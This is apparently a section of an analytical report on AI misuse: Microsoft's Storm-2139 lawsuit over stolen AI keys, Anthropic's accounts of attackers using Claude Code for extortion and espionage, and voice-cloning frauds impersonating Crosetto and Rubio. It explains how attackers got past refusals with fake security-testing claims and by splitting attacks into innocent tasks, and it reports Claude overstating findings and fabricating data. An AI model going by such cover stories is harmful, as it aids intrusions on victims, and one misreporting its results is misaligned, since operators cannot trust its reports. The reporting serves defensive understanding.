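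### Where the lawsuit stands

The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. A preliminary injunction normally means the judge found that the plaintiff is likely to win, which is a lower standard than proof at trial. No defendant is known to have admitted the claims in court, and there is no known final judgment.

Microsoft sued under federal laws written long before generative AI. It alleged computer fraud, bypassing technical protections on copyrighted software, racketeering and trademark misuse, and added two claims under Virginia law. The trademark claim arises because the label hidden in each image named Microsoft as its source. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) classifies the case under "Trademark".

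The complaint gives no total for Microsoft's losses. As an alternative to calculating them, it proposes damages of $200 to $2,500 per violation on each of two copyright claims, with at least 2,500 violations per claim. At 2,500 violations, that comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per claim. Collecting damages from individuals in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult, and the seizure and the names were probably worth more to Microsoft.

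Microsoft's page about its legal actions, which runs to June 2026, lists no arrest, settlement or judgment in the Storm-2139 case, though it does list such results in other cases. An Egyptian court imprisoned members of a phishing-kit group that Microsoft had disrupted through a similar civil action in 2024, and investigators made arrests in Nigeria over another phishing service. Microsoft would probably have mentioned a comparable success against Storm-2139, although criminal investigations can stay secret for years.

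The suit could also end without anyone contesting the evidence. Justia's *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8* records an earlier case in the same court, in which Microsoft sued unnamed defendants who filed no opposition. In 2015 the judge entered a default judgment and a permanent injunction. A similar outcome here would give Microsoft lasting orders against the group's infrastructure without a trial.

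A civil suit lets a company act quickly. Microsoft didn't have to wait for the police or know the defendants' names, and within weeks it had taken control of a website and obtained evidence. But it couldn't arrest anyone, and other sellers could move to a new web address.

### The trade in stolen access

Security researchers call the use of AI services through stolen credentials "LLMjacking", after the large language models (LLMs) behind many of them. *Inside Microsoft's Battle Against Cloud-Enabled Deepfake Threats* (Brucato and Chierici, 2025) connects Storm-2139 to this practice and to an ecosystem built around the relay software. The amended complaint alleges that Drago and Asakuri had versions of the relay that worked with several other companies' AI services. Cg-dot allegedly made one for Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google keys. Buyers could therefore have switched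 to other companies' services if only Microsoft had tightened its checks.

The size of the trade is much less certain. One of the anonymous tips to Microsoft's lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users and suggested that the thefts from Azure might run to millions. Nobody has publicly confirmed either figure, and the tipster wanted Microsoft to pursue the people running that relay.

Microsoft lists six operations that it disrupted through later legal action, between May 2025 and June 2026, and describes none of them as reselling stolen access to AI models. It tagged two of them "AI abuse", but one sold phishing kits and the other rented out virtual computers that criminals used for fraud. The list therefore doesn't show a growing market for stolen access. It is only weak evidence that resale is rare, though, because it covers only the operations Microsoft chose to pursue, and thieves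 also steal keys from other companies' customers.

Thieves had plenty of stolen credentials. Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords and financial data, infected more than 394,000 Windows computers between March and May 2025, according to the same page. Microsoft doesn't say how many of those computers held keys to AI services, or whether anyone sold those keys.

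## Claude Code in extortion and espionage

In 2025 Anthropic disclosed two campaigns in which attackers used Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. One, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, was a criminal extortion scheme. The other, GTG-1002, was an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. As with Storm-2139, almost everything known about the campaigns comes from the company whose product the attackers misused, and Anthropic hasn't named the victims.

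### One criminal and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal chose targets opportunistically, using Claude Code to scan thousands of remote-access systems and identify vulnerable ones. Once inside a victim's network, Claude Code collected passwords, disguised malware as ordinary Microsoft software, and copied personal and financial records.

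The attacker threatened to publish victims' files, whereas ransomware gangs usually encrypt them. Claude analyzed the stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim might pay, and drafted ransom notes that cited the victim's finances and the regulations that applied to it. Anthropic reports demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, though elsewhere in the same report it says some exceeded $500,000. It doesn't say whether anyone paid.

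The number of victims is also uncertain. Anthropic writes in the report that the operation "potentially" affected the 17 organisations, and in the accompanying post, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), that the criminal "targeted" them. Anthropic confirms thefts from several, including a defence contractor and a financial institution, but gives no total. The ransom notes it published are simulations by its staff, so outsiders can't judge the originals.

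To get Claude to cooperate, the criminal falsely claimed to be doing authorised security testing under support contracts. The criminal put this claim in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code used in every session.

Anthropic has been inconsistent about how much Claude did by itself. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*). In November, when Anthropic wanted to show that the espionage campaign was an escalation, it wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop" in the extortion case. Both statements can be true if Claude took part in every stage while a person directed it. But they show how loosely people use words like "autonomous", and the argument over the espionage campaign was largely about that word.

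### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), on 13 November. The operators had built software that gave tasks to several copies of Claude Code, tracked the results and moved the attack to its next stage. It also connected Claude to existing security tools, most of them open source.

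| Phase | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the targets and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested code to exploit them | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys and tried them on other systems | Approved the use of stolen credentials |
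| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Kept records of the whole attack | Apparently passed their access on to other teams |

The operators targeted roughly 30 large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some accounts confuse the number of targets with the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by stating that the group breached at least 30 organisations, although most of the attempts failed.

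If "a handful" means five, the operators succeeded against one target in six. That rate is hard to judge because nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets, and one good source can be enough for a spy. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later reported in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries, and that Claude prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal.

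### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which became the most quoted figure in its report. That figure can't be a share of the time spent, because Claude's share of the time was higher in two of Anthropic's examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and the operator spent two to 10 minutes on review. In the other, Claude took two to six hours to empty a database, and the operator took five to 20 minutes. If the longer jobs also needed the longer reviews, the operator accounted for about 3% to 5% of the total time.

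Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it hasn't published the calculation. It has also described the estimate in different ways, as a share of "tactical work", of the campaign and of its tasks. The estimate probably leaves out the work of building the framework, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that humans built the framework and that this was "the hardest part of this entire system".

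Anthropic has offered two other measures. The summary post for its full report puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December that one operator with Claude had done the work of a 10-person team (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Graham's figure would be the most useful to defenders because it describes how much labour an attacker saves, but he called it a preliminary estimate, and Anthropic has published no comparison to support it.

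Anthropic also misstated the speed of the attack in its summary post, first writing that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which lowers the rate by a factor of hundreds. In the full report, Anthropic gives the lower rate but still argues that the pace "proves" Claude was working autonomously. Several requests a second rules out a person typing each one, but not an ordinary script, which can easily work that fast.

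Guru and colleagues give better evidence of autonomy. They describe Claude adapting to systems it hadn't been told to expect and deciding what to examine next without waiting for the operator, which a fixed script couldn't have done. They also found that a human directed the final transfer of data to the attackers' machine. In November, Anthropic had listed downloading the results among Claude's autonomous actions in its database example. The two accounts may concern different victims, but the operators play a larger part in the theft in the later one.

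Claude also reported successes that hadn't happened. According to the full report, it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Some of the passwords it claimed to have obtained didn't work, and some of the discoveries it presented as important were already public. The operators therefore had to check everything, which takes skill and time. Anthropic gives no error rate and doesn't say how long the checking took, so the human share of the work may be larger than its examples suggest. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) suggests that these errors may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded.

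### Splitting an attack into innocent parts

Claude Code refuses plainly worded requests for help with hacking. When Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, asked it for a hacking program, it "bluntly refused". The spies got past such refusals in two ways.

Like the extortionist, they lied about who they were, claiming to work for security firms that were testing a client's defences. Real testers use much the same tools and methods as attackers, but they have the network owner's consent. Claude had no way to check from inside the conversation whether the owner had given permission.

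They also split the attack into small tasks. An administrator might well ask for a list of a company's servers, a check on which accounts have special privileges, or a table sorted by how sensitive its contents are, so none of these requests reveals a crime. Claude received only the individual tasks, while the plan connecting them was in the operators' framework. Graham added that the group spread the work over many accounts, so the history of any one account might also look harmless.

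A test like Cisco's, which sends a model one openly harmful request at a time, would not have found this weakness. Stricter refusals would not easily fix it, because they would also block legitimate security work. Guru and colleagues describe a partial remedy that Anthropic has since adopted. The company now sends riskier requests that could serve either attackers or defenders through a verification programme for security professionals, which checks users outside the conversation instead of relying on their word.

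The timing of the two campaigns is awkward for Anthropic. In August it published its account of the extortionist's cover story and said it had begun developing a classifier for that kind of activity. Much the same story then worked for the spies, whose first confirmed attacks came around the start of September at the earliest. The new classifier may have helped catch them, but Anthropic doesn't say which of its systems detected the campaign.

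### Detection across accounts and sessions

Anthropic checks the use of Claude for signs of cyberattacks with classifiers and YARA rules, a kind of pattern search that security firms normally use to recognise malware. Graham told Congress that one of these systems had prompted an immediate human investigation. Over the next 10 days, investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they identified them and notified the affected organisations. They could see a pattern in the combined activity that wasn't visible in individual requests.

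The first detection came within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack, soon enough to cut the campaign short. But emptying a database took only hours, so the group had time to succeed against some targets. Banning an account also does not remove a back door the attacker has already left in a victim's network. Since the operators had apparently handed their access to other teams, warning victims may have mattered more than banning accounts.

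Guru and colleagues later tried to identify what sets the most dangerous users apart. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each one a risk score out of 100. The score consists of up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to hide, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage.

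GTG-1002 had a risk score of 100, but the number of techniques it used would not have made it stand out. It used 30, compared with a median of 16, and several low-risk users used more. Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Asking Claude for help moving between systems inside a victim's network was a better warning sign. The 54 users who did so scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Far more users, 560 of the 832, had Claude help them develop malware, so most of the misuse was preparation rather than live intrusion like that in Anthropic's two big cases.

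This is useful for sorting known offenders but less informative about finding new ones, because Anthropic had already caught every account in the study. The study can't show how many attackers went unnoticed, or how many honest security testers would have scored as high. The scores also depend partly on the judgement of Anthropic's investigators, so it is unsurprising that the case they considered most serious scored highest.

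### The dispute over the espionage report

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the November report, mainly because they couldn't check it. Reports of this kind usually list indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". Murray said potential victims couldn't find out whether the group had attacked them too. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasted the report with one from October, in which the security firm Volexity published indicators for another suspected Chinese group that used AI.

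Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others. That may have protected the recipients, but everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account.

There was less disagreement about whether the attack was new. Beaumont said the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic had written that the group relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, and Graham told Congress that it used no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic considered the attack new because an AI model had linked the steps together. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York universities, called the attacks "trivial" but found the AI's role in coordinating them frightening.

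Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, raised the harder objection that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated. Settling this would require comparing the same operation with and without the model, and Anthropic has published no such comparison.

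Other research does make its account technically plausible, though none of it shows what GTG-1002 did. Researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework that used ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of 10 professional testers on a live network.

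Anthropic calls the campaign "AI-orchestrated" in its report's title, but Anthropic's Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He said a human had to review Claude's reconnaissance findings before it could move on to testing for weaknesses. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) uses the label "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the evidence better than Anthropic's title.

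Some critics thought Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported suspicions that the claims were a marketing tactic. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun wasn't neutral, since Meta releases such models, and Anthropic's full report doesn't mention open-source models. But Anthropic did use the case politically when Graham cited it in his testimony to argue for government testing of AI models and for keeping advanced chips from China. The report also disclosed that spies had fooled Anthropic's flagship product, so it seems unlikely to have been purely an advertisement.

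Outsiders can examine only part of the evidence for the attribution to China. Graham cited the network that the group used to hide its location, and targets that matched known Chinese interests. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, stopping for lunch and national holidays. The hours alone would fit anyone in the same time zone, and a careful impostor could fake them. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

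Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model over a private one. She suggested that they wanted the world to notice. Graham thought they used Claude because American technology was the best available. The choice looks less strange now that Anthropic has described other suspected spies who used Claude, including a Russian-speaking operator and a group in Changsha, China.

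The campaign now has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, but the entry doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's account. It lists about two dozen techniques, all with the same single reference, and the details match Anthropic's report. The mapping is useful to defenders, and critics had complained that the original report lacked one. MITRE identifies the culprit a little more cautiously than Anthropic, as a "likely China nexus" actor. Its summary is less careful than Anthropic's report about the number of victims, because it describes operations up to and including the removal of data "at approximately 30 entities" without mentioning that most of the attempts failed.

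### How the method had spread by 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that the espionage group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical, so they show who can now run such campaigns but not how common the campaigns are.

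In one case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist tracked 42 targets, broke into at least 14, and took about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions from a campaign-management platform. In another, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

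Klein had called building the framework the hardest part of the 2025 campaign. By 2026, developers had published similar frameworks for security testing that attackers could download, and two of the groups in the report used them. Their availability removes one of the better reasons to think that only a well-funded state could repeat the operation. Some attackers had also found ways to deal with their agents' false reports of success. The Changsha group, two of whose members were undergraduates, told its agents to provide evidence for the flaws they reported, and a Russian-speaking criminal group retested its agents' findings before relying on them.

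The report also weakens Beaumont's point that defenders could already detect the tools. The Russian-speaking spy, whom Anthropic connects with Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products recognised the spy's malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it escaped detection. The Changsha group used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security software and confirmed several in its own laboratory. Even so, Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique.

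Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. The argument over whether Claude did 90% of the work in 2025 or only half therefore matters less than it seemed to at the time.

Stolen API keys, which gave Storm-2139 its access to Microsoft's image models, now also help attackers avoid detection. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on other people's keys, switching between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. One of the ShinyHunters intruders used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This kind of misuse is harder to detect from an account's history, because most of that history comes from an honest customer.

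This time Anthropic published indicators for several of the groups, including network addresses, so organisations can search their own records for them. In July 2026, Microsoft had also described one of the Russian-speaking spy's methods, an attack on guests using hotel Wi-Fi. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the attack, but the evidence of what Claude contributed still comes from Anthropic.

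## The cloned voices of Guido Crosetto and Marco Rubio

The attackers who misused Claude Code had to pose as security testers, but copying someone's voice can take a smaller lie. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, says that an impostor needs only 15 to 20 seconds of a person's speech. The impostor uploads the recording to one of many online services, clicks a button claiming to have the person's permission, and types what the voice should say. Hudson and Natanson quote this description in *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*, their account of one of the two best-known cases of 2025.

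In two real-world attacks, impostors used the names, and apparently the voices, of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The fake Crosetto obtained almost €1 million from a businessman, who later recovered nearly all of it. The fake Rubio is not known to have obtained anything.

### How software copies a voice

A voice-cloning program generates new speech rather than rearranging recorded words. One part of the program, trained on many speakers, turns a recording of the target into a set of numbers that represents how that person sounds, including the pitch and tone of the voice. Another part, the synthesiser, has learned from many hours of other people's speech how to pronounce written text. It combines new text with the numbers for the target's voice to produce words the target never recorded. A short recording is enough because the program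 has already been trained to produce speech and needs only the characteristics of one person's voice.

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. The impostor talks into a microphone, and the software changes the voice but keeps the words and their timing. If it works fast enough, the impostor can hold a conversation. But the software needs a little speech before it can start converting, which causes a delay, and the impostor's phrasing may still sound wrong to someone who knows the target.

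A prepared voice message is much easier to fake than a live call. The impostor can remake it until it sounds right, and the recipient can't ask questions. Farid considers voicemail "particularly effective because it's not interactive". On a live call, the impostor has to answer quickly and may need to know things that only the real person would know.

Vijay Balasubramaniyan, whose company Pindrop sells protection against voice fraud, says there are now hundreds of cloning tools. In *Rubio impersonation campaign underscores broad risk of AI voice scams* (Axios, 2025), he says that using them is "all just push of a button". That is a fair description of making a voicemail, but the people who called in Crosetto's name needed much more than a cloning tool.

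### A ransom for hostages who didn't exist

By early February 2025, several of Italy's richest people had received calls from fake defence ministry officials. The calls appeared to come from government offices in Rome. According to Reuters' *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice* (2025), the callers passed the phone to a man they introduced as Crosetto, who asked for money to free Italian journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. He said the government could not be seen to be behind the payments. LaPresse (2025) reported that a fake general also took part.

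The journalists did not exist, but their story resembled that of Cecilia Sala, an Italian journalist who had come home in January after being held in a Tehran prison. L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto* describes the link to her case as an assumption, though it is a plausible one. Anyone who had followed the news knew that an Italian journalist could be jailed abroad and that the government would negotiate her release, so neither a second case nor the secrecy around it would have seemed strange.

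The callers' targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, Marco Tronchetti Provera of the tyre maker Pirelli, and the families behind the Beretta arms company and the drug maker Menarini. The Berettas and several others immediately suspected a scam. Crosetto learned of the calls and warned the public on X, according to Bloomberg's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation*.

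Massimo Moratti, a 79-year-old oil businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, believed the callers. "It all seemed real. They were good," he told the newspaper La Repubblica. He made two transfers to a Dutch bank account, expecting the Bank of Italy to repay him. L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto* puts each transfer at just over €470,000, while the news agency ANSA gives a total of €980,000. The callers asked him for another million and kept telephoning for days after he went to the authorities.

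Officials had expected the money to be hard to recover, but on 12 February they announced that they had found and frozen it in the Dutch account. Banks in the two countries then arranged its return. In September 2026, il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* reported that Moratti had received nearly all of it.

Investigators made less progress in finding the callers. They placed two Dutch account holders, aged 50 and 60, under investigation for criminal association aimed at fraud and impersonation. Both men had criminal records, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history*, but investigators thought they might be acting for others. On 20 February, ANSA (2025) reported that prosecutors had finished interviewing the targets and were still looking for the organisers. No trial or conviction is publicly known.

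The press named at least 10 people and families as targets, and only Moratti is known to have paid. The list was incomplete, and ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* reported on 13 February that investigators thought there might be more victims. Moratti's money was frozen, but otherwise even one success in a hundred calls would have been well worth the effort.

### A false Rubio on Signal

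In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov". Signal lets users choose their own display names, and this one looks like an official email address but isn't Rubio's. The State Department described the impersonation in a cable to its embassies and consulates on 3 July, and the Washington Post published the story five days later.

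According to the cable, the impostor contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two of them and sent one person a text message suggesting that they talk there. Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* gives the same account, based on the agency's own reading of the cable. The department also found that someone had impersonated other members of its staff by email.

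The department thought the impostor was probably trying to manipulate the recipients "with the goal of gaining access to information or accounts". Officials did not disclose what the messages said. They saw no direct cyber threat to the department, but if an impostor took over a foreign minister's account, for example, anything American diplomats had sent there could leak. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes the cable on this risk.

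One official, speaking anonymously, called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated", according to Michigan Public's *Impostor uses AI to impersonate Rubio and contact foreign and U.S. officials* (2025). The department had an interest in playing down the incident. Hudson and Natanson wrote that it was unclear whether any of the five had replied, but nobody has reported a loss.

US authorities did not know in July 2025 who was responsible, and there is still no publicly known suspect or arrest. The targets might suggest a foreign intelligence service, since foreign ministers hold secrets a spy would want. But Farid pointed out that an operation like this doesn't require a sophisticated actor, so anyone with the right phone numbers could have tried it.

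### The campaign in the FBI's notices

The FBI had publicly warned in May 2025 that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April, often to other current or former officials. After gaining the recipient's trust, the impostors might send a link that supposedly led to another messaging service but gave them access to the recipient's accounts.

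In December the FBI published much more detail in *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), which dates the activity to at least 2023 and describes a typical conversation. The impostor usually starts with an ordinary text message and almost immediately suggests moving to an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. There the impostor discusses a subject the victim knows well, such as trade policy, and may offer a meeting with the president or mention a possible seat on a company's board.

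The impostors then ask some victims for a copy of their passport, a transfer of money abroad or an introduction to someone they know. They ask others for an authentication code, the short number a service sends to check that a login is genuine. The code lets them connect a new device to the victim's contact list. CyberScoop's *FBI says ‘ongoing’ deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* quotes an FBI footnote explaining that the impostors then write to those contacts, posing as the last victim or as someone else the new targets might expect to hear from.

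Moving to an encrypted app wouldn't seem suspicious to many of these targets, because officials in the Trump administration regularly used Signal for government business. The move may also take the conversation off government phones, which Axios noted usually have stronger identity checks than personal ones. Signal's encryption prevents outsiders from reading a message in transit, but it doesn't prove the account belongs to the person named on it.

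The Rubio case fits this pattern well. The impostor used a Signal account, left voice messages and was suspected of seeking access to accounts. An earlier case, which the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025, also fits. Someone had apparently obtained the contacts from the personal phone of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and senators, governors and business executives then received messages and calls in her name from a number that wasn't hers.

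Neither FBI notice names Rubio or Wiles, however, and the bureau declined to comment on Rubio's impostor. It also hasn't disclosed how many people or groups are involved. The campaign it describes may be the work of several unrelated groups using the same methods, which seems more likely now that the FBI has moved the start from April 2025 back to 2023.

### What the voice added

Nobody has compared the same fraud with and without a cloned voice, so there is no way to measure exactly how much the voice contributed. But the impostors in the Crosetto and Rubio cases used it at different points and alongside different tricks.

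| | Crosetto | Rubio |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Supposed ministry staff and a general, calling from what looked like government numbers | A Signal account with an official-looking name |
| Voice | A live call | Voicemails for at least two of five targets |
| Urgency | Hostages in danger | Not disclosed |
| Secrecy | The government could not appear to be involved | Not disclosed |
| Request | Bank transfers, with a promise of repayment | Probably information or access to accounts |
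| Known result | Almost €1 million paid, nearly all of it returned | None |

In the Crosetto case, much of the deception was complete before Moratti heard the cloned voice, because the number on the screen and the polite staff had already led him to expect Crosetto. He would presumably have hung up if the voice had sounded wrong, but it only had to convince a listener who expected the minister, and only over the phone.

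Secrecy probably mattered more, because it explained why a minister would need a private citizen's money and discouraged Moratti from asking anyone else about the request. A call to the ministry's switchboard could have ended the fraud. The supposed hostages gave him a reason to act quickly, and the promised repayment made a mistake seem less costly.

Some of the other targets may never have heard the cloned voice, so their suspicions don't show that it was unconvincing. ANSA reported that prosecutors had interviewed people who spoke to the fake minister, a fake general or others posing as staff, but it didn't say how many had spoken to each.

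In the Rubio case, the impostor may have left voicemails for only two or three of the targets. The cloned voice was probably meant to make an unfamiliar account seem genuine. The FBI similarly describes voice messages as a way for impostors to establish rapport before they try to get into an account. The impostor gains access through the link or the code, and a victim could hand over a code in a text conversation without hearing any voice.

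Impostors can also deceive people by text alone. *UK prime minister mistakenly texts Susie Wiles impersonator* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, exchanged texts with someone posing as Wiles. The impostors the FBI describes usually rely less on urgency than Crosetto's did. They flatter their targets with talk of a presidential meeting or a board seat, which gives the targets a reason to provide personal documents when asked.

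A voice is probably most convincing when the victim knows the speaker personally. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of its parent company, asking for urgent transfers abroad. He then got a phone call from someone who sounded like Paolo Nastasi, a lawyer he knew. Molesini recognised the voice, and the bank sent about €95 million, mostly to China and Hong Kong. It has since recovered €59 million. The rest had already been converted into cryptocurrency, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026), which also covers two similar bank frauds.

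Even there, the voice was only one of three parts of the fraud. The message came first, and emails that appeared to be from Nastasi's law firm supplied the account details. An unexpected call from a lawyer asking for €95 million would probably have failed by itself. Molesini isn't under investigation.

### How certain it is that the voices were synthetic

A skilled mimic can impersonate a politician without any software, so a victim's statement that the voice sounded exactly right is evidence of a good imitation but not of how the impostor produced it. To show that the voice was synthetic, investigators would need a recording to analyse, records from the service that generated the voice, the software on a suspect's computer, or a credible confession.

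There is little public evidence that the callers used AI to clone Crosetto's voice. Reuters attributes that claim to Crosetto, who didn't receive the calls. An early ANSA report, *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025), said the callers had "allegedly" used an AI-generated voice, but the agency dropped the qualification within days. L'Unione Sarda wrote only that the callers had imitated his voice. Prosecutors are not known to have published a recording or a forensic analysis.

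The fraudsters also held a live conversation, which is harder to fake with software than a voicemail but comparatively easy for a good mimic. Crosetto often speaks in public, so either a mimic or a cloning program would have had plenty of material. In 2026, il Giornale presented the AI-cloned voice in the Fideuram fraud as an advance on earlier cases, including Moratti's. One journalist's comparison is not a finding, but it shows that the AI explanation of the Crosetto calls, which is plausible but unproven, had not become settled fact.

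The evidence for a synthetic voice is somewhat stronger in Rubio's case. The State Department described the voice as AI-generated in a cable to its own diplomats, which it had less reason to embellish than a press release. A voicemail also leaves a recording, so the department may have had audio to analyse. But it hasn't published the recordings or explained how it reached its conclusion. The cheapest cloning tools can produce a voicemail from Rubio's many public speeches, so a clone would be the simplest explanation even without a forensic test.

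The evidence of AI use is weaker for Wiles. Some recipients of the calls heard a voice like hers, but the Wall Street Journal reported only that AI may have generated it. The FBI is more definite about the campaign as a whole, but also gives no evidence for individual messages. Its December notice says voice fraud "may incorporate AI-generated voices", so some messages may not have used them.

The evidence is stronger in a smaller American case. In November 2026 a Florida court sentenced David Anthony Sanchez to 47 months in prison for impersonating the online streamer N3ON in a fraud that took about $260,000 in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). Newsroom America's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months for AI Voice Impersonation* (2026), citing court records, reports that Sanchez set up false accounts,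 signed agreements as N3ON and sent an AI-generated recording to confirm that the streamer would promote a new cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, and neither charge depends on how he made the recording. Still, investigators identified the sender and traced what he did, which nobody has publicly done for the Crosetto or Rubio impersonations.

A much larger prosecution may produce more evidence about live calls. In November 2026 US prosecutors accused three men of using AI to imitate the voices and images of chief executives and lawyers, and of taking at least $129 million from companies. One of them, Jacob Soall, allegedly read from a handwritten script while posing as British lawyers (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). If so, a person chose and spoke the words, and any software changed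 only how he sounded or looked. Lawyers for another of the men, Guy Sheetrit, deny that he was involved.

### Calling back

The best defence is to find a phone number for the supposed caller independently and ring it, as the FBI advises. This works equally well against a cloning program and a human mimic, and it doesn't require the victim to hear any difference between a real voice and a copy. The FBI also recommends listening closely to tone and word choice, but it admits in the same sentence that real and cloned voices "can sound nearly identical".

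The victim has to find the number independently. Moratti's callers used false numbers, including one with a Rome prefix that looked like the ministry's. A fraudster can fake the number that appears on the victim's screen, but someone who dials the ministry's real number will normally reach the ministry.

Several people may seem to confirm a story when the same fraudsters are behind all of them. Molesini received a message, a call and emails that all agreed, but the fraudsters had sent them all. In the alleged $129 million scheme, a fake chief executive asked an employee to sign a confidentiality agreement and then contact a lawyer, who was also fake. The employee might well have thought that speaking to the lawyer was a sensible check, but it would have been one only if the employee had looked up the law firm's number instead of using the contact the fake executive supplied.

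The FBI also advises people, mainly families, to agree on a code word in advance. This would suit a finance department too, but it's less useful for a foreign minister who receives a first message from Rubio, or a businessman who hears from a minister he rarely speaks to, because they are unlikely to have agreed on a word. If the call is live and not a voicemail, they could instead ask a question that only the real person could answer. A code word also stops working once someone gives it to an impostor.

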